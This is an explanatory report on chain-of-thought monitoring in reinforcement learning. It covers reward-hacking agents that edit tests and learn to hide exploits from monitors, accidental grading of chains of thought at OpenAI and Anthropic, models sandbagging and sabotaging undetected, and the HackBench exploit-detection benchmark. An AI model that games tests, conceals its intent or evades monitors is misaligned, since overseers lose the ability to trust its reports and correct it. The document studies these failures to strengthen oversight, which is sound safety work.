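Early in training, adding the monitor to the reward was a clear improvement. By the halfway point, the baseline agent was worse in that it often produced nothing acceptable, but the monitor showed that something was wrong. For the agent trained with the monitor in its reward, the problem would have seemed to go away to a developer who had only the monitor's output.

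A monitor that also read the code changes would probably have caught many of these cheats, which were simple edits to the tests. But GPT-4o missed 40% of the frontier model's exploits when it was given only actions and outputs, so access to the code does not make up for an uninformative chain of thought.

### Two ways to lower the penalty

The second agent's reward is a version of S − λM, where S is 1 if the tests pass and M is 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought. If the agent gets no reward when the tests fail or the monitor flags its chain of thought, the reward is S − M with a floor of zero.

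Let h be the share of attempts that use an exploit, and e the monitor's recall on them. Ignoring false alarms, the average penalty is

λ × h × e.

Suppose that the agent exploits in 60% of attempts (h) and the monitor's recall is 95% (e), so the monitor flags 57% of attempts. If the agent reduces its exploits to 6% of attempts and its chains of thought stay as open as before, the monitor flags 5.7%. If the agent exploits as often as before but recall falls to 9.5%, the monitor also flags 5.7%. Both cases produce the same penalty and the same chart of detections.

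Concealment can spread because an exploit earns more when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. An attempt that openly describes its exploit passes the tests but triggers the monitor, so it earns 0. An exploit that goes unmentioned earns 1, the same as an honest success, so training makes both more probable. The agent doesn't need to plan any deception, because some chains of thought happen to leave the exploit out.

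### When honest attempts pay better

Which of the two wins depends partly on how often an honest attempt succeeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives enough figures to work out an example. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a flawed test system. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. When exploits started to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. If all the code compiled, an honest attempt earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points.

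With a penalty of 3 points and false alarms on 10% of honest attempts, the averages become

honest attempt: 1.55 − 0.3 = 1.25
exploit: 3.5 − 3e.

At a recall of 90% the exploit earns 0.8, so honest attempts pay better. They stop paying better when recall falls below 75%. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other conditions:

| Penalty | Honest success rate | Exploits pay better when recall is below |
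|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | Always, even at 100% recall |
| 3 | 35% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 35% | about 43% |

The experiments, with ten runs per setting, fit this pattern. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hardest problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. A penalty of half the reward for correctness did not reduce exploits. A very large penalty caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to an activation probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

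However, a monitor's recall changes as the model trains. The researchers built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real judges and probes that had been equally or more accurate before training. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but if a judge consistently accepts a certain kind of explanation, training rewards the model for writing it. One such kind of explanation accompanied 5% of exploits in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge. This model wrote no chain of thought, so the evasion occurred in its answers and activations.

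Baker and colleagues expect complicated exploits to be harder to hide from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because an agent may need to work them out in writing. They expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

The reward for the chain of thought can also agree or conflict with the reward for the outcome. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes these cases. The two rewards conflict if the tests reward an exploit and the monitor penalises only mentions of it. Training can then remove the mentions while preserving the exploit.

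Developers often add a third term that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then maximise the average of

S − λM − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, maps the results of such training when the monitor is an activation probe that looks for signs of deception. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise its findings. Outcomes depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the regularisation β and the optimisation pressure. At β = 0.0001, reward hacking and evasion of the probe were common. With a sufficiently high β and detector penalty, honest models emerged.

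This is likely because regularisation penalises large changes to the model. If the original model can't easily fool the probe, it must change a lot to learn how, and attempting the task honestly may then avoid the probe's penalty with a smaller change. A high β also limits how much the model can learn about the task, so developers can't raise it indefinitely.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* disagrees with the Atlas on one point. It found that a penalty in the reward was enough to make a model shift its activations away from what a probe detects, even though training never passed gradients through the probe. The models first learned exploits that the probe had misjudged from the start, and shifted their activations only after these exploits had become common.

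### Supervising only the output

A developer might try to protect the chain of thought by applying M only to the final output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, explains that this could work because such training supervises the chain of thought only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain information that the output is rewarded for leaving out, such as an intention to misbehave.

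The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training a model not to mention something in its answers can also lead it to omit that from its chain of thought, as Baker and colleagues had warned. The reward also reinforces the whole attempt, so a chain of thought that tends to lead to an acceptable-looking answer becomes more likely even though no monitor has read it.

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), Jacob Drori and colleagues found that this spillover can occur. Zhou and Tao cite another paper, by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which obfuscation learned from output supervision carried over to tasks outside the training. These results don't imply that all output training makes chains of thought useless. The frontier model in Baker and colleagues' first experiment was also trained on its outcomes, and its reasoning remained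 very informative.

For someone who relies on a chain-of-thought monitor, this is a possible silent coupling, since nobody gave the chain of thought a score.

### The same reading at 9% and 94% exploits

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low monitor score means that training has worked. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, using an environment adapted from the Atlas. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the main reward, and two hidden tests. The usual exploit was to write a program that just returned the answer to the visible test. An attempt counted as an exploit if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one.

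The monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer. They cut a chain of thought short, had a frozen copy of the model answer from that point, and checked how often this answer matched the one the model eventually gave. A fixed answer to a visible test is available immediately, so settling early was a sign of an exploit. One monitor averaged over five cut points, and the other, which needed less compute, used a single cut after the first quarter of the text. On stored attempts, the first monitor ranked a random exploit above a random other attempt 75% of the time, and the second did so 73% of the time.

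The researchers put each monitor in the reward for three runs of 120 steps, then scored 128 attempts from each final model:

| Monitor in the reward | Median monitor score | Exploits | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Five cuts, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
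| One cut, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

All six monitored runs have a median score of zero, but their exploit rates range from 9% to 94%. Runs with the same monitor differ only in their random seed. Checking the mean would not have revealed the exploits either. For the single-cut monitor, the run full of exploits had the lowest, and therefore best, mean score at 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the two better runs. In the runs with many exploits, the models had learned to begin with generic planning text, which postponed the answer until after the cut.

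A low score was easy to reach because the penalty applied only to attempts that committed earlier than their group's average. It therefore always pushed towards later commitment, whether or not the eventual answer was honest. Three runs per monitor and one run without a monitor are too few to tell whether the penalty reduced exploits. But one good run and one bad run with the same reading are enough for the argument, and the table contains several of each.

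A third monitor, an activation probe, failed simply because it was reading the wrong data, as with the unmarked log in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers had tested it at the end of the program, but the training code applied it after an extra question and answer, where its score was practically zero from the first step. All three runs ended with more than 95% exploits.

### The dispute over training against monitors

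Based on its experiment, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends that developers not apply strong optimisation pressure to chains of thought. It accepts that light pressure can produce more capable and better-behaved models, but points out that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. A company that wants to show users a clean version of the reasoning can have a separate model write a summary.

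Others had made the argument before there was an experiment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." On this view, a monitor is valuable mainly as evidence, and it loses that value when it is used in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* applies the same reasoning to accidental training, warning that optimisation pressure on signals meant to be held out of training can make evaluations seriously misleading.

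Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with treating such training as forbidden. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show which proxies are safe to use. A monitor also needs only to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn, which is the comparison in the break-even calculation above. Nanda wants more research and doesn't claim that frontier developers should already use these methods.

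*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further and tentatively favours using some monitors in training, provided they are strong and varied, while keeping others for evaluation. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, since both want to keep some monitors out of training.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, which Nanda co-advised, provides the best evidence for training against monitors. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems and chose a more capable judge. In a medical chat task where the model could earn points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced such answers to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge cut the rate of fabrication by 86.2%, while the improved probe cut it by only 9%. The researchers could measure these effects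 because they had separate labels for the bad behaviour.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a simple model of the choice. It concerns scheming, in which a model hides misaligned aims, but the arithmetic applies to any monitored behaviour. Let A be the prior probability that training produces a well-behaved model, W that it produces one whose misbehaviour the monitor catches, and H that it produces one whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates the W models, and multiplies the ratio of A to H by a factor R. The new probability of hidden misbehaviour is

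H / (RA + H).

This is lower than H only if R > 1 + W/A. If A is 60%, W is 30% and H is 10%, then with R = 1 hidden misbehaviour rises from 10% to 14% and good behaviour rises from 60% to 86%. Hidden misbehaviour becomes less likely only if R exceeds 1.5. If A is 30% and W is 60%, R has to exceed 3. The case for caution is therefore stronger in training runs where the monitor catches more misbehaviour.

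Nobody knows R in advance. The post suggests estimating it by training against some monitors and evaluating with others whose errors are unrelated. A commenter doubts that enough such monitors exist, and the evidence supports that doubt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, three models trained against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. Much of what fooled one judge also fooled the others, so checking the results with a second judge that seemed independent would have given false reassurance.

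More capable judges held up better, so the optimistic view may still be right. But if it is wrong, the harm depends on the monitor. Nanda says it isn't settled whether interpretability tools are useful for auditing models, so developers may not lose much by damaging one. Chain-of-thought monitoring, however, already caught 95% of the instances of two widespread exploits in a frontier training run. On present evidence, developers have more to lose by putting that monitor in the reward than by experimenting with a probe.

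### A measure that stays outside the reward

Both sides need a measure of what the model actually did, and it must never have been used in the reward. Baker and colleagues undid the agent's changes to the tests, and Zhou and Tao ran hidden tests. Neither check depends on how the model describes its work. Both can undercount exploits, since a program with enough hard-coded answers could pass them, but they exposed failures that the monitors' scores did not show.

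With such a measure, developers can track h and e separately. If exploits become rarer while recall on the remaining ones holds steady, the behaviour has improved. A fall in detections is only weak evidence of improvement if recall has collapsed. To measure recall, developers have to examine attempts that the monitor did not flag. If they check a random sample of 300 and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about 1% of unflagged attempts.

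A measure of cheating can also enter the search indirectly. Baker and colleagues note that with a reliable general measure, developers could stop training before the model starts concealing its cheating, and keep the early gains. But if they use the measure to choose among many checkpoints or penalty sizes, they need a fresh check for the final result, as they would after repairing an evaluator.

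Planted weaknesses provide ground truth for coding tasks. For many other tasks, no program can check whether the model cheated, and people may not be able to either. Baker and colleagues conclude that in such cases it may be safer to leave the chain of thought unrestricted and use it only for monitoring.

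## Chains of thought graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can only decide whether to train against a monitor if they know what their training rewards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had been wrong about this. Both companies had meant to keep chains of thought out of the reward, but discovered that the graders or code that computed it had access to them in part of their reinforcement learning. Nobody had chosen to penalise anything in the chains of thought, so nobody was checking whether the models had learned to write them differently.

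### How the reasoning reached the reward

The record of a reasoning model's attempt at a task consists of the chain of thought, c, and everything else, x, including the model's actions and answer. The developers wanted the reward to depend only on x, as R(x). If a programmer passes the whole record to the reward code without removing c, the reward becomes R(x, c). If a grader then penalises stated plans to cheat, training can produce a model that still cheats but no longer states its plan, as Baker and colleagues found.

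In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error in some training environments had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected environments covered operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reward code included a preference model, a model trained to predict which responses people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although others have since applied it to all three models.

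OpenAI's disclosure followed in May. The company had run a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought over its past training runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. OpenAI said this affected at most 3.8% of samples. The affected models include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of its post and revised it in response to Redwood's criticism.

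Redwood Research lists two earlier, similar mistakes by Anthropic. In one, a separate technical error exposed chains of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, the reward for Claude Opus 4 could depend on its chain of thought because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this. The second mistake came from a disagreement or misunderstanding about policy rather than a bug, so a scan of the code would not have flagged it.

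### How long nobody noticed

Neither company gave a start date with its figures, but the order of events gives a rough idea of the timing. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its documentation described the small error near the end of training. The larger error affected the same model, but Anthropic reported it only in April, after it had also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Finding the small error had evidently not led Anthropic to the larger one.

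OpenAI found the exposure by scanning past training runs, so the affected runs had already finished. Outsiders had no way to notice it earlier. Before OpenAI disclosed the problem, Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's errors had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training. The post's evidence was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. That inference was reasonable, but a model can still write some openly incriminating text after a small amount of grading, so reading its chains of thought reveals little about how it was trained.

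A simple audit would have caught the 8% error. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of attempts are exposed, the chance that at least one of the 100 shows a chain of thought is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

If 1.5% of training examples had their chain of thought graded by accident, the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an auditor who checked 100 examples at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. At 0.01%, the chance would be only 1%, and the auditor would need to check about 30,000 examples to raise it to 95%. Errors usually occur in particular environments, so checking a few examples from every environment would be more efficient than sampling at random. It would also make sense to check the last part of training separately, since Redwood thinks that even the small error in Opus 4.6 could have affected behaviour because it came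 so late.

Whoever does the inspection also has to know that chains of thought shouldn't be graded. Redwood guesses that several groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider and describes these guesses as wild speculation.

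### Exposure and influence

Reward code that receives a chain of thought doesn't necessarily use it. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argued that Anthropic's error had probably done no harm, because the affected tasks have checkable results and Claude's thinking should not affect the score. Another replied that a model acting as judge would mark down a stated plan to cheat, even if its job was only to assess whether the task was complete. Developers also tend to include general rules of conduct in a judge's instructions, and those rules would count against stated bad intentions. Some of the rewards came from preference models, so the reply is right about at least part of the exposed training. The first reader is probably right about tasks where a program only compared a number with the correct answer.

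An experiment can separate the two cases. Take a stored attempt, leave x as it is, replace the chain of thought c with a different one, c′, and calculate

R(x, c) − R(x, c′).

If the difference is larger than the variation from scoring the same record twice, the reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood proposes running this check automatically on random attempts. The check needs no retraining and, unlike inspecting the inputs, directly measures how much the reasoning affects the reward.

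Anthropic has not published a test of this kind. It says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Two results in its report are indirect evidence on this question. In the first, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If the model had hidden information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have removed that information and made the answers worse. This is evidence that the model doesn't use a secret code, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't rule out that the model leaves things out of its written reasoning.

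The second result comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the share in which the model succeeded unnoticed rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The exposed training could have caused this rise. But Opus 4.6 had the same error and still scored near 0%, so the exposure alone doesn't explain the rise, unless it affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's attempts. Mythos Preview is also much more capable, which may be enough to explain the difference.

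Fixing the reward code doesn't remove every influence on the reasoning. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had learned from earlier ones, and some models further back had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Anthropic also passed some of the transcripts through filters that could read the chain of thought. Such a filter has the same effect as Vesper's, except that it selects the reasoning the next model will imitate. Redwood expects this inheritance to be a problem at OpenAI too, because OpenAI sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

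Anthropic otherwise tries to keep its monitors separate from training. When a monitor finds a problem, engineers look for the cause, build a small test that reproduces it, and use that test to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. Anthropic compares the monitor, the small test and the training data to the test, validation and training sets used in machine learning. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor's findings still reach later models through the engineers, but these findings reveal much less about the monitor than a score on every attempt would.

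Anthropic also measured how much a monitor's feedback helps a model to evade it. It took exploits that its training-time monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but Anthropic would still have treated every exploit as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the exploits fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this second setting unrealistically demanding because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor. That argument depends on knowing what enters the reward, and Anthropic had been wrong about this for the chains of thought of three models.

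### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI did more to find out whether its accidental grading had changed the models. It first scanned past runs. Such a scan can show which graders received chains of thought and how often, so it is good evidence about direct exposure, but it can't show whether the model changed as a result. It also provides little evidence about indirect influences, such as training on transcripts from an exposed model or spillover from grading outputs.

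OpenAI next scored attempts with two graders, one that could see the chain of thought and one that couldn't. Any two graders will disagree sometimes, so as a baseline it compared graders that all lacked access but had slightly different prompts. Seeing the chain of thought changed the rewards no more than these small differences in wording did. The comparison would have detected a grader that often rewarded or punished the reasoning, which was the most worrying possibility.

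It could easily have missed a weak effect. Redwood considers it plausible that two graders without access would disagree on 3% of attempts just because of their prompts. Detecting an increase from 3% to 4%, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, would then take about 5,300 attempts per comparison, and detecting an increase to 3.1% would take about 460,000. Even very large samples wouldn't reliably identify a weak effect if the baseline depends on which prompts OpenAI chose. Redwood would have preferred to see the average difference between the rewards with and without access, taken over many prompts and divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show how much of the training signal came from the chain of thought.

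The third test tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. A model that has learned to leave its misbehaviour out of its reasoning should therefore score lower, but the score stayed fairly constant. This is good evidence against a general loss of monitorability, though it covers only the kinds of behaviour evaluated.

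The score stayed constant, but it might have risen if no grader had seen the reasoning. To check, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant again without the exposure, and the score was about the same. This is the best-controlled of the five tests because it compares two versions of one model. However, it uses the same score as the third test, so it would miss the same problems. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at greater length and whose chain of thought is presumably more important to monitor.

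OpenAI also graded chains of thought on purpose in several experiments to see how much training it takes to change them. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments graded more samples this way than the training of any affected released model did. The accidental grading therefore probably had no visible effect either, as long as the property in question responds to training at a similar rate. These results don't contradict Baker and colleagues' earlier finding that much stronger pressure makes a model hide its cheating.

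### Fifteen attempts in a million

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading is unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its reviewer writes that the tests removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is about rare, specific effects, which every test could miss.

The review illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Suppose that in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it has a misaligned goal, such as gaining power. The grader lowers the reward in those attempts and ignores the chain of thought in all others. During training, the model learns not to mention the goal. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same.

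For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the share of all attempts in which this penalty would occur is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or 15 in a million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. (That would be the right product for 1%, a rate that Redwood uses elsewhere for how often a grader might react to the reasoning.)

Fifteen in a million could still amount to many penalised attempts, because the training run may be enormous. Redwood guesses that it could have involved ten trillion tokens. If an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, that would be a billion attempts, with 15,000 penalised for mentioning the goal. A model could plausibly learn to avoid a particular kind of statement from that many examples.

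Small effects can accumulate because they always push in the same direction, while most of the variation in reward is unrelated to the chain of thought and tends to cancel out. After N attempts, a constant push of size δ adds up to Nδ, and random variation of size σ adds up to about σ√N. If δ is a thousandth of σ, the two totals are equal after a million attempts, and the push is ten times as large after 100 million. A δ of that size would be hard to detect by comparing graders on a few thousand attempts, but it would still affect training.

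Redwood uses a similar rule to estimate how much training pressure the chain of thought received. If the chain of thought's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's total variation, training on N attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which the chain of thought determined the whole reward. The reviewer bases this rule on the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small steps, and knows of no strong evidence against it. Frontier developers probably know better whether it holds.

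This also explains why academic experiments offer limited reassurance. Redwood thinks the run may have been so large that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it involved more reinforcement learning, on a smarter model, than almost any published study of how training damages monitorability. The correct fraction is ten times smaller, which weakens this argument. The argument may still hold, but only OpenAI can check, because it treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

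OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they consider the hypothetical case unlikely but could not share their justification. There is a good argument for their position that doesn't depend on secret information. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of all its attempts, not only the exposed ones, a run of a billion attempts would contain a million such statements. People or monitors looking for anomalies would almost certainly have found some of them. Redwood makes much the same point, and adds that the disappearance of something milder or more ambiguous might have gone unnoticed.

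The experiments with deliberate grading are OpenAI's best published reply to the problem of scale. Most of them had more affected samples than the released models, so they don't rely on the scaling rule. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured, but questions whether other properties change at the same speed. Training might change a habit that affects nearly every chain of thought, such as sounding confident, faster or slower than one that affects very few, such as occasionally mentioning a bad goal.

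Redwood puts the probability that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or similar content at about 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects the chain of thought to remain useful for catching harmful actions, since the model would probably still have to write down how it would carry them out. Developers would lose an early sign that the model had bad aims. Missing that sign could also make the next models worse if they learn from this model's outputs.

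The most useful additional test would combine Redwood's two reviews. OpenAI could insert a sentence about a misaligned goal into the chains of thought of stored attempts and have the affected grader score them again. Such a statement might occur naturally once in 1,000 attempts, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about five. With insertions, all 5,000 would contain one, which would make even a small penalty detectable. If the scores didn't change, that would rule out the hypothetical case for that type of statement. If they did, OpenAI would have a value for δ, which it could combine with the true scale of the training. The inserted sentences would have to resemble what the model itself might write, because the grader could score obvious insertions differently.

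Readers who trust OpenAI more will find the evidence more convincing. Redwood's reviewer finds OpenAI's post very reasonable if the missing details support its conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that the company reports selectively. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions before publication. He also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because inheritance from earlier models and spillover from output training may well harm monitorability more. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the contributors, makes a similar guess about Anthropic in Redwood's earlier post. He thinks Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but not mainly because of the accidental exposures.

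### Later practice and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This documentation could include the results of a scan for exposed chains of thought, so that the check happens before or during training rather than after it. The statement about graders is valuable only if someone keeps testing it, because OpenAI and Anthropic both believed something similar while their graders were being shown chains of thought.

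OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without triggering the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text.

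The overview describes these findings as largely based on adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushes the model to avoid detection. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the model's system card to show that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths, so response length alone doesn't explain the decline.

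This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. If the two models misbehaved equally often, a fall in the monitor's recall from 90% to 45% would also halve the flags. There is no evidence that recall fell that far, and Astra respects restrictions better than Sol in other OpenAI evaluations. But the halving alone is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be if monitorability had stayed the same.

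Accidental grading could have caused the decline, but there is no particular reason to think it did. OpenAI's overview gives no cause. If the company's statement about graders applies to Astra's training, that rules out direct grading, but Astra could still have inherited habits from earlier models. Greater capability is another possible cause, since a model that can do more without writing down its steps has less need to reveal them. *Fortune (2026)* reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which reuses the same layers several times and so can do more computation before each piece of text. The safety experts it interviewed worried mainly about the precedent, and did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Separating these causes would take controlled comparisons like the retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant, and these would be expensive for a model of Astra's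 size.

Astra's results make the earlier tests somewhat more credible, because OpenAI's evaluations evidently can register a decline. A score that never moved would be weak evidence that accidental grading had done no harm. The stable scores for the GPT-5.4 models are therefore stronger evidence than they were in May, though they still provide no information about rare statements that the evaluations don't elicit.

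Outsiders can now do more of the checking. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of older models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and o3, and has released datasets and code so others can run the evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment. In November it agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Its access includes training data and records of training interventions, the kind of evidence Redwood had to take on trust. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level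 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI now wants common industry limits on model capability, and suggests that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on whether developers can still monitor the model. This would give developers a strong reason to preserve monitorability, but also a reason to pick the checkpoint with the best monitorability score or adjust the training until the score is high enough. The score would then influence which models exist, even if no grader ever saw a chain of thought. Some of OpenAI's evaluations rely on private or restricted data. An outside assessor could reserve a similar set for the final decision and never share the results with the people training the model.

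## Finding evaluator exploits in agent logs

Outside assessors who gain access to a developer's records still have to find the few lines that reveal an exploit. An agent's log contains every command it issued, the computer's output and often its chain of thought. Vesper's reviewer reads only finished programs, and some exploits are not visible in them. For example, a classifier may look the same whether or not the agent used the test labels to choose it.

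*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, Meta's test of how well language models find exploits in agent logs. It has 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research, each containing an exploit. The median length is 264 commands and just over a million characters, but the median number of commands that belong to an exploit is one. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute would need almost 18 hours to read a log of that length.

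### How HackBench labels its exploits

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 produced the logs by working on 13 research tasks with only a command line. They rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and the exploits that did occur were of only a few kinds, such as fabricated results. Li and colleagues collected 41 logs with natural exploits and inserted exploits into another 128.

Each inserted exploit was one of eight types, such as training on test data or leaving bad results out of an average. GLM-5.2 added the exploit's commands to a real log and rewrote any later output that those commands would have affected. For example, if an added command changes a results file, a later command that prints the file has to show the new contents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the addition was an exploit and whether the log was still consistent. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

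The researchers know exactly which commands they added, so these labels are precise, but they may be incomplete. If the original agent also cheated and nobody noticed, a monitor that caught it would lose points for a false alarm.

To find natural exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol read each log in eight pieces, and people checked the candidates it found. HackBench therefore contains few, if any, natural exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. This probably makes the exploits in the natural logs easier to detect than a random sample of cheating would be, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the monitors tested.

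Labelling also takes knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues mention a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which agents froze weights or stopped training as soon as they reached the target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate ones. The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. On that view, a labeller needs to know what the task was for but doesn't have to guess whether an agent meant to cheat.

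### What an F1 of 64.88 means

Each monitor receives a log with numbered commands and returns the numbers of those it thinks belong to an exploit. Precision, P, is the share of the returned commands that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the exploit's commands that the monitor returned. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Claude Opus 5 did best, with a precision of 69.68%, a recall of 72.64% and an F1 of 64.88. Meta's Muse Wonder came second with an F1 of 61.47, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53. GLM-5.2 came last, although it had written the inserted exploits.

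Opus 5's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall because Li and colleagues calculate all three for each log and then average them. If a monitor returns one of an exploit's ten commands and nothing else, its precision on that log is 100% and its recall is 10%, but its F1 is 18%. Averaging by log also limits the influence of logs with many labelled commands. One log has 383, which is 29% of the benchmark's total, and would dominate a pooled score.

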